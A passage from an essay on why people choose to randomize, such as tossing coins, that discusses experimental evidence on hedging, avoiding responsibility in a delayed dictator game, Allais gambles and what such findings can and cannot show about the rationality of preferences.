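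An applicant who chooses only for herself might submit contradictory rankings to hedge, but not to make the procedure fair. If she is unsure whether she would prefer Berlin or Munich, she might hedge even if she didn't mind taking responsibility for the choice. The clearinghouse data alone can't distinguish hedging from a wish to avoid responsibility.

Responsibility also matters when other people are affected. Sandroni and colleagues describe a version of the dictator game by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) in which the computer became more likely to choose at random the longer the dictator waited. The recipient never learned who had decided. About 30 per cent of dictators waited so long that the computer chose for them. They may have wanted a fair procedure, or they may have wanted to be selfish without taking the blame.

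### What a finding about preferences can settle

These experiments can show that a redescription misstates someone's preferences. If a person says she values a fair toss, her other choices may fit a procedure tag, or they may show that she was hedging. The results so far suggest that people toss coins for several reasons, so no single encoding will describe everyone who does it.

These results can't show that the preference is rational. More people in Munich made inconsistent choices between Allais's gambles than let the computer divide the money, and we can't tell from either percentage whether they were making a mistake. Broome's principle requires that a fair win really be better than a gift, which no survey of mothers can establish. But Dreier's test depends only on the mother's own preferences, so an experimenter could apply it by asking her.

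Experiments can also reveal that a preference depends on a false belief. One participant in Los Angeles wanted to "increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options". Varying the answers can't do this when only one round counts, because the chance of winning any given amount is an average of the two lotteries' chances. The participant might well stop varying their answers if someone explained this. The mother already knows that tossing a coin won't produce a second treat, so the same explanation would give her no reason to stop tossing one.
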